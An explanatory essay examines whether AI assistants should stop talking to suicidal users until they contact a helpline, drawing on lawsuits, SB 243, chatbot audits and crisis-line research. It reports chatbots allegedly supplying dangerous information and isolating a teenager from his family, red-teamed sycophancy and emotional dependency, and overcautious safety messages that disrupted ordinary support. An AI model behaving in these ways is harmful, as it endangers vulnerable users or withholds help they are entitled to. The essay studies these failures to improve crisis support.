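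*News Alert* reports that he had a few dozen chats a day in January 2025, 1.6% of which contained self-harm language, and about 300 a day by April, 17% of which did. The Raines blame the increase on the February change in OpenAI's rules.

The timing is weak evidence for that claim. Adam may have written more because he was becoming more distressed, and the complaint also alleges harm from other features of ChatGPT, such as its memory and its tendency to agree with users. The most serious allegations are that ChatGPT gave him dangerous information and came between him and his family. An assistant could have kept talking to him without doing either. The case may show that staying engaged is dangerous when other safeguards fail, but it can't show that ending the conversation would have been safer.

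The Raines asked the court to make ChatGPT automatically end conversations in which users discuss self-harm or suicide methods. That rule would have ended Adam's conversations even if he had called a crisis line, so it was a limit rather than a helpline requirement.

OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Even if it did, the plaintiffs' figures suggest that many of his messages about self-harm got no such reply. At 200 chats a day in March, 11% of them with self-harm language, there would be about 680 such chats that month. The first ten days of April would add about 510. If each "chat" was one message and ChatGPT made exactly 100 referrals, all in those six weeks, it referred him to help about once for every twelve such messages. The true rate could be higher or lower, because "more than 100" has no upper limit and some of the referrals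 may have come earlier.

If Adam did receive over 100 referrals, that would also show that a user can be referred to help many times without getting enough of it. He might have ignored a condition on support too, or he might have met it and been safer. We can't tell which from either the plaintiffs' account or OpenAI's.

By October 2026, people had filed at least 13 lawsuits alleging harm from GPT-4o, the model Adam used, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. OpenAI has retired that model and says newer ones follow its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. At the newer rate, a user who wrote about self-harm 50 times a day, as Adam seems to have done in April, would still get a reply that broke the policies about every two days.

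### California's law

A California law in force since January 2026 requires companion chatbots to refer users who mention suicidal thoughts to crisis services (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*). The law, Senate Bill 243, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs, but not those that only do something like customer service. A company may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless it has a protocol for preventing suicidal content. The protocol must include referral to a crisis line, and the company must publish the details. New York has had a similar law since November 2025.

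Under SB 243, a company may not operate the chatbot without a protocol, but a user who ignores the referral can go on talking. The law doesn't require companies to make users contact a helpline before continuing, though it doesn't seem to forbid this either.

The law also doesn't say what a chatbot should do after the user declines a referral. From July 2027, companies must report to the state each year how many referrals they made. A company can meet this requirement whether its chatbot refers every suicidal user once and then drops the subject or helps them work out whom to call.

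### What happens after the user says no

In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues tested how chatbots respond when a user mentions suicide. They ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies, 150 with each chatbot. Every conversation opened with one of 15 messages written by clinicians. Five of the messages expressed a passive wish to be dead, five expressed active suicidal thoughts, and five expressed an intention to act.

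Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the simulated user declined, for example by saying he would rather keep talking to it. The user kept declining until a reply contained no referral or he had declined ten times. He then asked to change the subject and sent ten messages about medieval history. Nepal and colleagues defined persistence as the number of refusals after which the chatbot was still recommending outside help, from 0 to 10. One AI model checked each reply for a referral during the conversations, and another later coded the content of the replies. The second model's codes matched a human rater's on 90.9% of judgments in a sample of 100 replies.

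All 2,550 conversations included a referral, and in 99.7% it came in the first reply. Almost all of these referrals named a specific resource, such as a crisis line. The chatbot also asked about the user's safety in 72.6% of first replies.

The chatbots varied widely in how long they kept recommending outside help after the user refused it. Mean persistence ranged from 0.01 refusals for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after one refusal in at least half of their conversations. In 27.4% of all conversations, the chatbot was still recommending outside help after the tenth refusal.

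The severity of the opening message made less difference than the choice of chatbot. Chatbots persisted through only 1.26 more refusals when users said they intended to act than when they expressed a passive wish to be dead. But after the change of subject, chatbots were much more likely to bring up outside help again if the user had expressed intent (68.4% of conversations, compared with 40.0%).

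Nepal and colleagues compared an older and a newer version of five chatbots, and the newer version persisted less in every pair. Persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI pairs. It fell only slightly in the two Claude pairs because it was already close to zero in the older versions.

Chatbots that stop recommending outside help sooner are not necessarily worse. When one user declined help, Claude Opus 5 replied, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere", and asked whether he was safe, but did not mention the crisis line again. He may find that more helpful than hearing the same recommendation again. But chatbots that stopped recommending outside help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. Nepal and colleagues point out that programmes training ordinary people to help someone suicidal aim to connect that person to others.

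The chatbots rarely asked why the user was refusing help. Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help, 173 (2.0%) asked what was stopping the user, such as cost or a bad experience with a crisis line. The most persistent chatbots produced many of those 8,818 replies, so the 2.0% figure mostly reflects their behavior. The Chinese model GLM 5.3 had the highest rate, asking in 12.2% of its replies after a refusal.

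The audit also recorded whether each reply offered to continue the conversation. Even a phrase like "I'm here" counted as an offer.

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals (% of conversations) | Asked about safety (% of replies) | Offered to keep talking (% of replies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.3 | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 91.3 | 11.0 | 26.3 |
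| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0 | 97.0 | 94.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 50.3 | 82.5 |
| ChatGPT default model | 0.0 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The last two columns cover replies after a refusal. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped referring immediately, so its figures come from about one such reply per conversation, compared with about ten for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

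The two Gemini Flash models and xAI's Grok 4.7 rarely offered to keep talking. The other 14 chatbots did so in at least 82.5% of replies. A chatbot can make this offer while continuing to recommend outside help. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna offered to keep talking in almost every reply, and in two-thirds of its conversations it was still recommending outside help after ten refusals.

The Gemini models and Grok did not offer to keep talking, but they kept answering as long as the user kept writing. Still, a suicidal person who gets the same referral ten times, with no question about his safety and no sign that he is welcome to stay, may feel that he is being sent away. He might then stop mentioning suicide, even though the chatbot has not made its support conditional.

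### Did chatbots fail to refer in 35% of tests?

A second study from October 2026 seems to contradict the first. Nix (2026) reported in TIME, in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to resources. *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help*, a UA.News summary of the article, says they failed to do so in 35% of test dialogues.

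*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a study for the company Scale AI, tested 25 models on 718 conversations in which clinicians and crisis counsellors had written the user's messages. For each conversation, a clinician approved a list of things a good reply should do, and three AI models judged whether the final reply did each of them.

In 35.3% of the conversations in which a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one action the clinician had specified for connecting the user to help. A model could miss an action by recommending a general crisis line when the clinician wanted a more specific service.

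Rein and colleagues looked more closely at 200 of the conversations with a missed action. In 94.5% of them, the model offered some route to human help, and in 77.0% it named a crisis line or an emergency service. The models offered no route in the other 5.5%, which corresponds to about 2% of all the conversations in which they fully recognised the crisis (5.5% of 35.3%). In about 6% of the conversations with full recognition, the final reply offered no route, although an earlier one sometimes had.

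That is much closer to Nepal's result, and other differences may explain the remaining gap. All of Nepal's opening messages expressed at least a wish to be dead, most of them in plain words. Rein and colleagues also included people who only hinted at suicidal thoughts, and others with psychosis or eating disorders. The 35.3% covers only the conversations in which the models met every recognition criterion, about two-thirds of those for which the comparison was possible. Failures to refer may be more common in the other third.

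Overall, the best model met 88.4% of the clinicians' criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4%. The median model scored 94.5% on avoiding harmful content but only 46.0% on calming the situation. Longer replies tended to score higher, partly because they have room to meet more criteria, so the scores may overstate how much better the top models would be for a person in crisis.

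One model returned no reply in 7.5% of conversations. This happened in 34.2% of conversations where the user became increasingly agitated, but in only 0.8% of those where the user was planning suicide. A test that rewards refusal would count each missing reply as a success, although for the user it is much the same as having the conversation end without a referral.

*DistressBench* also offers some support for the Raines' worry about long conversations. In a separate exercise, testers held 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with a Gemini model, tried to make it behave badly, and recorded at least one violation in 18. Excessive agreement with the user was the most common, occurring in 15 conversations, and emotional dependency occurred in 10. Because the testers were looking for failures, these results don't show how often ordinary users encounter them.

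### Does any assistant have a helpline requirement?

None of these company rules, laws or tests describes an assistant that refuses to continue until the user contacts a crisis line. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, its models should do the opposite. But such an assistant may still exist. Nepal and colleagues did not record whether a reply made further conversation depend on a call, and Rein and colleagues scored replies against lists of good crisis-support practices.

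Both teams also tested the underlying models rather than the apps people use. A company could add a helpline requirement in its app, through extra instructions or a separate filter, and neither study would have found it. Small companion and wellbeing apps may be the most likely to have one, since their developers can write their own instructions for a larger company's model. Researchers could check by running Nepal's script in the apps and recording whether the assistant keeps talking after the user declines to call.

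## Should an assistant stop talking until the user contacts a helpline?

An assistant with a helpline requirement uses the conversation as leverage, because a suicidal user can continue it only by contacting a crisis line. The case for doing this depends on three claims:

- A trained person can help more in a crisis than an AI assistant can.
- Users are more likely to contact that person if the assistant stops talking.
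- Carrying on the conversation can make a user more reliant on the assistant or do other harm.

Some evidence supports the claims about human help and about harm. No study seems to have tested whether ending the conversation leads more users to call a helpline, and users' accounts of being turned away suggest that some would hide their thoughts or leave.

### Is a crisis line better than an assistant?

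Many clinicians think so. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, interviewed ten mental health professionals and six people who had used chatbots for support. The professionals generally wanted chatbots to refer people in crisis to human help, because nobody can predict how a distressed user will take a chatbot's reply. In NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University argues that a person who intends to die needs someone trained to assess the risk and get them into care.

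The evidence for crisis lines is encouraging but limited. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2014) describes a study in which callers said they felt less suicidal by the end of the call. The study had no control group, so some callers might have felt better anyway. In another study it describes, only 35% of suicidal callers given a new mental health referral had made or kept an appointment two to four weeks later. Nobody seems to have compared a crisis line with an AI assistant in a randomised trial.

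A helpline also needs someone available to answer. In August 2025, The San Francisco Standard's *Crisis hotlines are getting wiped out* reported that a California support line was losing 80% of its state funding. The line's director expected it to answer only a fifth of its 30,000 monthly calls.

If a popular assistant required users to contact a helpline, it could add a lot of calls. A million or more ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts each week. If a tenth of them called a line because ChatGPT insisted, lines around the world would get 100,000 or more extra calls a week. By comparison, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues report in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* that the Dutch national line had about 151,000 phone and chat conversations in all of 2022.

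Someone in immediate danger is probably better off with a crisis worker, who may be able to send an ambulance. The advantage is less obvious for someone whose suicidal thoughts come and go and who wants to talk for an hour.

### Would stopping lead to more calls?

Most people who see a crisis line's number do not seem to call it. Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues advertised the American crisis line to people searching for suicide-related terms (*Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*, 2023). Google showed the ad 16,505 times, which led to 101 calls (0.6%). In Quebec, fewer than 2% of clicks on a suicide-prevention ad led to a crisis chat, according to *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec’s Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform*. Some searchers were probably not suicidal, which would lower both figures.

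But uptake is also low among people who have reported suicidal thoughts. About 3,800 people a month take an anonymous test for such thoughts on the Dutch line's website. Van der Burgt and colleagues report that 70% of them meet the test's threshold for severe suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the line.

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 Americans who had turned to an AI chatbot during a mental health crisis. None of them reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. Only four had been actively suicidal, so many of the others may not have needed a helpline. The sample is also small. If one in twenty such users called a helpline, a sample of 53 would include no callers about 7% of the time.

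Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock's *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* found much higher use of crisis services among people whose posts on Koko, an online peer-support app, suggested a crisis. Of those who only saw a list of services and later answered a follow-up question, 39.8% said they had used one. But most users did not answer, and if none of them had used a service, the true figure would be 16%.

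Over half of the people Ajmani and colleagues surveyed had never tried a helpline, so there is plenty of room for a requirement to increase use, and a first call might change some minds. One clinician in Tang's study suggested something close to a requirement. The chatbot would give the user a list of resources, later ask whom they had called, and tell them to pause and call if they had called nobody. She thought users would not want to disappoint a chatbot they felt close to, so the proposal uses the relationship to put pressure on them.

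How well requiring a call would work depends on why people don't call. Among Koko users who told Jaroszewski and colleagues they were unlikely to use a crisis service, the most common reason, given by 53%, was that they just wanted to chat. A requirement might persuade some of these people, because calling would let them go back to chatting. But 43% did not want anyone to call the police and 14% had no phone, and stopping the conversation would solve neither problem.

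People at higher risk may also be less willing to call, though the evidence is mixed. In a second campaign by Onie and colleagues, people whose searches expressed suicidal intent clicked on the ad less often than people looking for help (3.5% against 6.3%). *Using Google Search Ads to Promote Lethal Means Safety in Military Veterans* reports a similar pattern. On Koko, however, users at higher risk were no less likely than others to say they would use a crisis service.

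### Can more conversation do harm?

The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who has herself had suicidal thoughts, told the psychiatrist Allen Frances that suicidal thinking can bring relief, which makes it more likely to return (*Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, 2025). A chatbot that agrees with everything may strengthen that cycle. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* cites research in which flattering chatbots made users more confident in their own beliefs and less willing to repair conflicts with other people. A suicidal person who has fallen out with family may need to repair those relationships.

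Ajmani and colleagues report more hopeful results. After the conversation, 20% of their respondents sought professional care, 18% talked to a friend or relative, and 22% tried a coping method the chatbot had suggested. One said the chatbot had kept them going until they could call their therapist in the morning. But the survey had no comparison group, and people harmed by a chatbot may have been less likely to take part.

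Some conversations with an assistant probably help and others do harm. That is a reason to improve what the assistant writes, and perhaps to limit how long it talks to one person. It is a poor argument for requiring the user to call a helpline, because he returns to the same conversation after the call. If that conversation was making him worse, the call may not make it any safer.

### What people do when a chatbot turns them away

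*It happened to be the perfect thing* (Siddals, Torous and Coxon, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people about using chatbots for their mental health. Most said that safety messages had disrupted the support they were getting. Li, 18, compared it to losing "your last chance to talk to people". A.D., 25, was unsettled when a chatbot flagged one of his messages, and he began to avoid the subjects he thought had caused the flag.

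Anna, who was 24 and depressed, had already called a local crisis line and told the chatbot that the call hadn't helped. The chatbot kept telling her to speak to a professional. She would have met a helpline requirement before the conversation began. A requirement that didn't count her earlier call would have sent her back to a service that hadn't helped her.

One of Tang's interviewees felt ashamed, another felt betrayed, and a third switched from ChatGPT to Gemini. One man was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to get help, but later decided that it had been right and wished he had listened earlier. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, which he said made the advice easier to accept.

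Responses to the survey that Tang and colleagues ran before the interviews were also less negative than the quotations. The 32 users and 21 professionals rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Users gave an average rating of 3.6 and professionals 4.1, both close to the midpoint. Both groups expected the effects to be worse in the first few hours than over the following weeks.

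These studies are small, and many of the refusals had nothing to do with suicide. One man got a medical warning after mentioning that alcohol made him more tired than it used to. None of the interviewees described a chatbot that would resume once they had called a helpline. Their accounts show that some people respond to rejection by censoring themselves or going elsewhere, but we can't infer from them how many would do so if a chatbot required them to contact a helpline before it would continue.

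### Lies, silence and liability

An assistant usually has no way to check whether a user has called. Crisis lines often promise anonymity, and Van der Burgt and colleagues could not find out which of their participants had later contacted the Dutch line. The assistant has to take the user's word for it, so refusing to talk until the user calls would shut out people who admit they haven't called but not those who lie about it.

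The Koko trial shows how hard such reports are to interpret. Some users told the app that it had misread their post and that they were not in crisis. Of those who answered the follow-up question, 41% said they had used a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some had been in crisis after all. Some may instead have said yes without contacting anyone.

A false claim could also make the assistant less careful. If it believes that a crisis worker has just spoken to the user, it may ask fewer questions about his safety. Critics have a similar fear about no-suicide contracts, that they make clinicians less watchful.

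Users don't have to lie to avoid the condition; they can leave, use vaguer words or never mention suicide again. Studies of concealment suggest that some people would probably stop mentioning suicide, though none of the studies tested the effect of losing a conversation. A clinician in Tang's study said that after she had acted on a suicide risk, clients felt she had broken their trust and took the attitude, "Now, I'm not going to tell you anything."

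In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, Miers and Yeh argue that lawsuits will push companies towards this kind of mistake. If a company can be liable for any conversation later linked to a suicide, its safest course may be to recommend a crisis line at the first mention of distress or end the conversation. Miers and Yeh think this would stop people from disclosing distress and drive them to places with less oversight. They suggest that lawmakers consider shielding companies from some liability so that those companies keep investing in better support.

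So far, the main chatbots have not clearly moved in that direction. In Nepal's audit, newer versions dropped referrals sooner than older ones, despite the lawsuits. Liability can also encourage useful changes. OpenAI could prevent the worst failures the Raines allege without ending conversations, and a broad liability shield would weaken its incentive to prevent them. The danger Miers and Yeh describe is greater if courts or lawmakers treat every long conversation about suicide as a failure, whatever the assistant wrote.

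### How far the comparison with contracts goes

A clinician who asks for a no-suicide promise and an assistant that insists on a helpline call both depend on what the person chooses to tell them. But some differences between them make the worries about contracts apply more strongly to the assistant, and others less strongly.

| | Clinician | AI assistant | Parallel with contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
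| Power to hospitalise | Can often help to detain a patient | Cannot detain anyone | Weaker |
| Follow-up | Can phone or arrange another visit | Usually waits for the user to return | Stronger |
| Ease of leaving | Hard on a ward, easier in outpatient care | Very easy | Mixed |
| Existing relationship | May have built trust over months | May feel close to the user but repairs trust less well | Mixed |
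| Duty of care | Well established | Still in dispute | Weaker |

A user has less to fear from telling an assistant about suicidal thoughts than from telling a psychiatrist. But a helpline requirement brings some of that fear back, because the helpline may be able to send the police. Companies may also gain more power to intervene. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said in late 2025 that it might be reasonable to call the authorities about a seriously suicidal young person whose parents could not be reached. OpenAI had not made this a policy.

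Lack of follow-up is a bigger worry with an assistant than in a clinic, where a patient who won't promise not to attempt suicide may be watched more closely or admitted to hospital. A user who won't call a helpline gets less help than before if the assistant stops talking, and there might be nobody to notice if he never comes back. A crisis-line worker at BRAVE Bay Area, a Californian rape crisis centre, told The San Francisco Standard that her service would "never end the call on someone in crisis".

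A user who can open another chatbot in seconds has less reason to lie about contacting a helpline. But he is also more likely to leave the assistant for good, and the next chatbot may be less safe. A user who feels attached to a particular assistant may be more willing to lie so that he can keep talking to it.

The clinician whose clients stopped confiding in her said that a therapist can hope to repair the relationship after a breach of trust, but she doubted that an AI could. However, an assistant has less of a relationship to damage if the user has only just opened the app.

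Duty of care matters mainly in deciding whether the condition is a threat. By Wertheimer's test, a therapist threatens her patient if she puts conditions on care she already owes him. What an AI company owes its users is less clear, but a company that has encouraged a user to rely on its assistant for months has a weaker case for cutting him off.

There is no good evidence that no-suicide contracts themselves cause suicidal behaviour, so even a close parallel with them would not prove that a helpline requirement does harm. The comparison is more useful for showing how a requirement might go wrong, particularly if the assistant mistakes a user's word for evidence of safety.

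### Sophie Rottenberg

An assistant that asks nothing of a suicidal user can also fail them. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. NPR reports that she had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Months after her death, the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation on Rottenberg's laptop.

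She had plenty of people to turn to. She was living with her parents, who had helped her find a therapist and doctors. Her father is a psychologist who studies depression and has had it himself. She used ChatGPT mostly for recipes, job applications and other everyday tasks, but had also told it to act as a therapist called Harry.

When she mentioned suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT praised her for sharing them and gave her six steps to follow, including seeing a professional, making a safety plan and contacting a crisis line. NPR could not establish whether she contacted one.

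Sophie's mother, Laura Reiley, believes that ChatGPT kept her daughter from opening up to other people. Without it, she says, more of the distress would probably have spilled over into Sophie's real relationships, and Sophie "might be alive today". This is plausible, because a person who gets relief from telling a chatbot may feel less need to tell anyone else.

It is also possible that Sophie would have told nobody. Many people hid suicidal thoughts from those closest to them long before chatbots existed. A third of Ajmani's respondents had turned to a chatbot because they were afraid of being judged, and 26% because they did not want to burden anyone. Nepal and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found little connection between people's intentions to seek help for suicidal thoughts from chatbots and their intentions to seek it from other people. If chatbots usually replaced human help, we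 might expect people who favoured one to avoid the other. But the survey measured only intentions, and we can't tell from a general pattern whether a chatbot replaced human help in Sophie's case.

A helpline requirement might have got Sophie to call a crisis line, and the call might have saved her. But the requirement might also have led her to hide her suicidal thoughts from ChatGPT too. She could also have met it without anyone who knew her finding out, because a crisis worker would not normally have told her therapist or parents. Since she already had a therapist, it might have been more useful for ChatGPT to ask whether the therapist knew, and then help Sophie work out how to tell her.

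### Three replies to a refusal

Suppose a man tells an assistant that he has been thinking about killing himself. The assistant expresses concern and recommends a crisis line. He says he doesn't want to call anyone and would rather keep talking. The invented replies below show three ways to respond.

| Approach | Reply |
|---|---|
| Stop | "I can't continue until you've contacted a crisis line. Please come back once you have." |
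| Drop the subject | "That's fine, we don't have to talk about it. How is the job search going?" |
| Stay and ask | "We can keep talking. Do you think you might act on these thoughts tonight? And what puts you off calling?" |

If the assistant stops talking, the user may call a helpline. He may also say he has when he hasn't, or close the app, and the assistant won't know how much danger he is in. If the assistant keeps talking but drops the subject, he learns that one refusal is enough to end any talk of getting help. The assistant can find out both how urgent the situation is and what is stopping him from calling only if it keeps talking with him about getting help.

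Suppose he says he won't do anything tonight but is afraid a crisis line would send the police. The assistant can tell him that this is uncommon, without promising that it never happens. The Koko app told its users that emergency visits followed fewer than 1% of calls. The assistant can also suggest that he ask the crisis worker about the policy on sending police before he gives any details, or offer him a choice between calling and texting. One of Tang's clinicians recommended offering this choice because it reminds people that they have some control.

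If he still says no, the assistant can ask whether anyone he trusts knows how he feels. If he mentions his brother, the assistant can help him write a short message, such as "I'm having a bad night. Can you ring me?" After he has sent it, the assistant can bring up the crisis line again, in case his brother doesn't answer or the thoughts get stronger. The assistant keeps talking to him even when he refuses, while still looking for a person who can help.

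If the user says he might act tonight, the assistant should be much more direct. Whiteside suggests telling someone in acute danger that the aim is to get through the next ten minutes, then offering to connect them to a crisis line and stay with them during the call. The assistant should also urge him to contact emergency services and get someone to be with him. This makes the call easier without making the conversation conditional on it.

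### The evidence from gatekeeper training

An assistant that keeps talking to the user is following the principles of gatekeeper training, which teaches ordinary people such as teachers to help someone who may be suicidal. In one well-known programme, Question, Persuade, Refer, the helper asks directly about suicide, persuades the person to accept help and connects them to it. In the example, the assistant asks whether the man might act tonight, addresses his fear of the police, and helps him reach his brother or a crisis line.

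Gatekeeper training improves helpers' knowledge more reliably than their behaviour. Wyman and colleagues tested Question, Persuade, Refer in a randomised trial with staff at 32 American schools. After about a year, trained staff knew more about suicide and felt better able to help, but these gains alone did not lead them to identify more suicidal students. Behaviour changed most among staff who had already been talking to students about distress. The trial did not show that the training prevents suicide, and it provides no direct evidence about chatbots.

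Two trials have tested asking people what stops them from using a crisis service and then responding to the answer. On Koko, half of the users in crisis saw only a list of services. The other half also had to say how likely they were to use one. Those who said they were unlikely could choose from a menu of common worries and read a short, sympathetic answer to each. Among users who later answered a question about whether they had used a service, 48.9% of the second group said they had, compared with 39.8% of the first.

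That difference is worthwhile if it is real. But only 41% of users answered the follow-up question, the results were self-reported, and one of the three researchers had co-founded Koko. The trial also can't separate the effect of the answers from the effect of asking people how likely they were to seek help.

The Dutch trial found no immediate benefit from tailoring messages that encourage people to contact a helpline. Van der Burgt and colleagues recruited people with severe suicidal thoughts who said they were not very likely to contact the national helpline. They asked everyone why, then gave half of them a message tailored to their reason and the other half general advice. The most common reason was that their problems did not seem serious enough. In the tailored group, 33.1% clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7% in the general advice group. The tailored group said they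 were slightly more likely to contact it later.

Both groups in the Dutch trial had to say what was holding them back, so the trial tested only the tailored answer. Being asked the question might still have helped. About a third of these reluctant participants clicked through, whereas fewer than 10% of test-takers normally visit the contact page. But the participants had volunteered for a study, and its last page gave them a simple choice between leaving and contacting the line.

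The evidence for asking about obstacles is therefore modest but better than the evidence for stopping. Asking also takes little effort, though chatbots rarely do it.

### Choosing a trusted person in advance

One way to involve someone the user knows is ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature, which can alert a person he has chosen. The chosen person has a week to accept the role, and either person can end the arrangement at any time. When ChatGPT encourages the user to reach out to his contact, it also suggests ways to start the conversation. OpenAI aims to have staff review each case within an hour, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI to alert 'Trusted Contact' if it detects potential self-harm risk*.

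The suggestion to contact someone directly is close to what the assistant did when it helped the man write to his brother. In FutureFive's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Trusted Contact for adults* (2026), Arthur Evans, head of the American Psychological Association, says choosing a trusted person beforehand can make it easier to reach out. He is not neutral, because OpenAI worked with the association on Trusted Contact, but safety plans rely on the same idea.

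No published study seems to show whether Trusted Contact leads to more conversations with friends and family or fewer suicide attempts. The feature may do little for someone who first hears of it during a crisis, because the contact has to accept the invitation before OpenAI can send an alert. Someone hiding suicidal thoughts from everyone may also not want to name a contact. An assistant could therefore suggest the feature when a user is calmer and help them decide whom they would want alerted.
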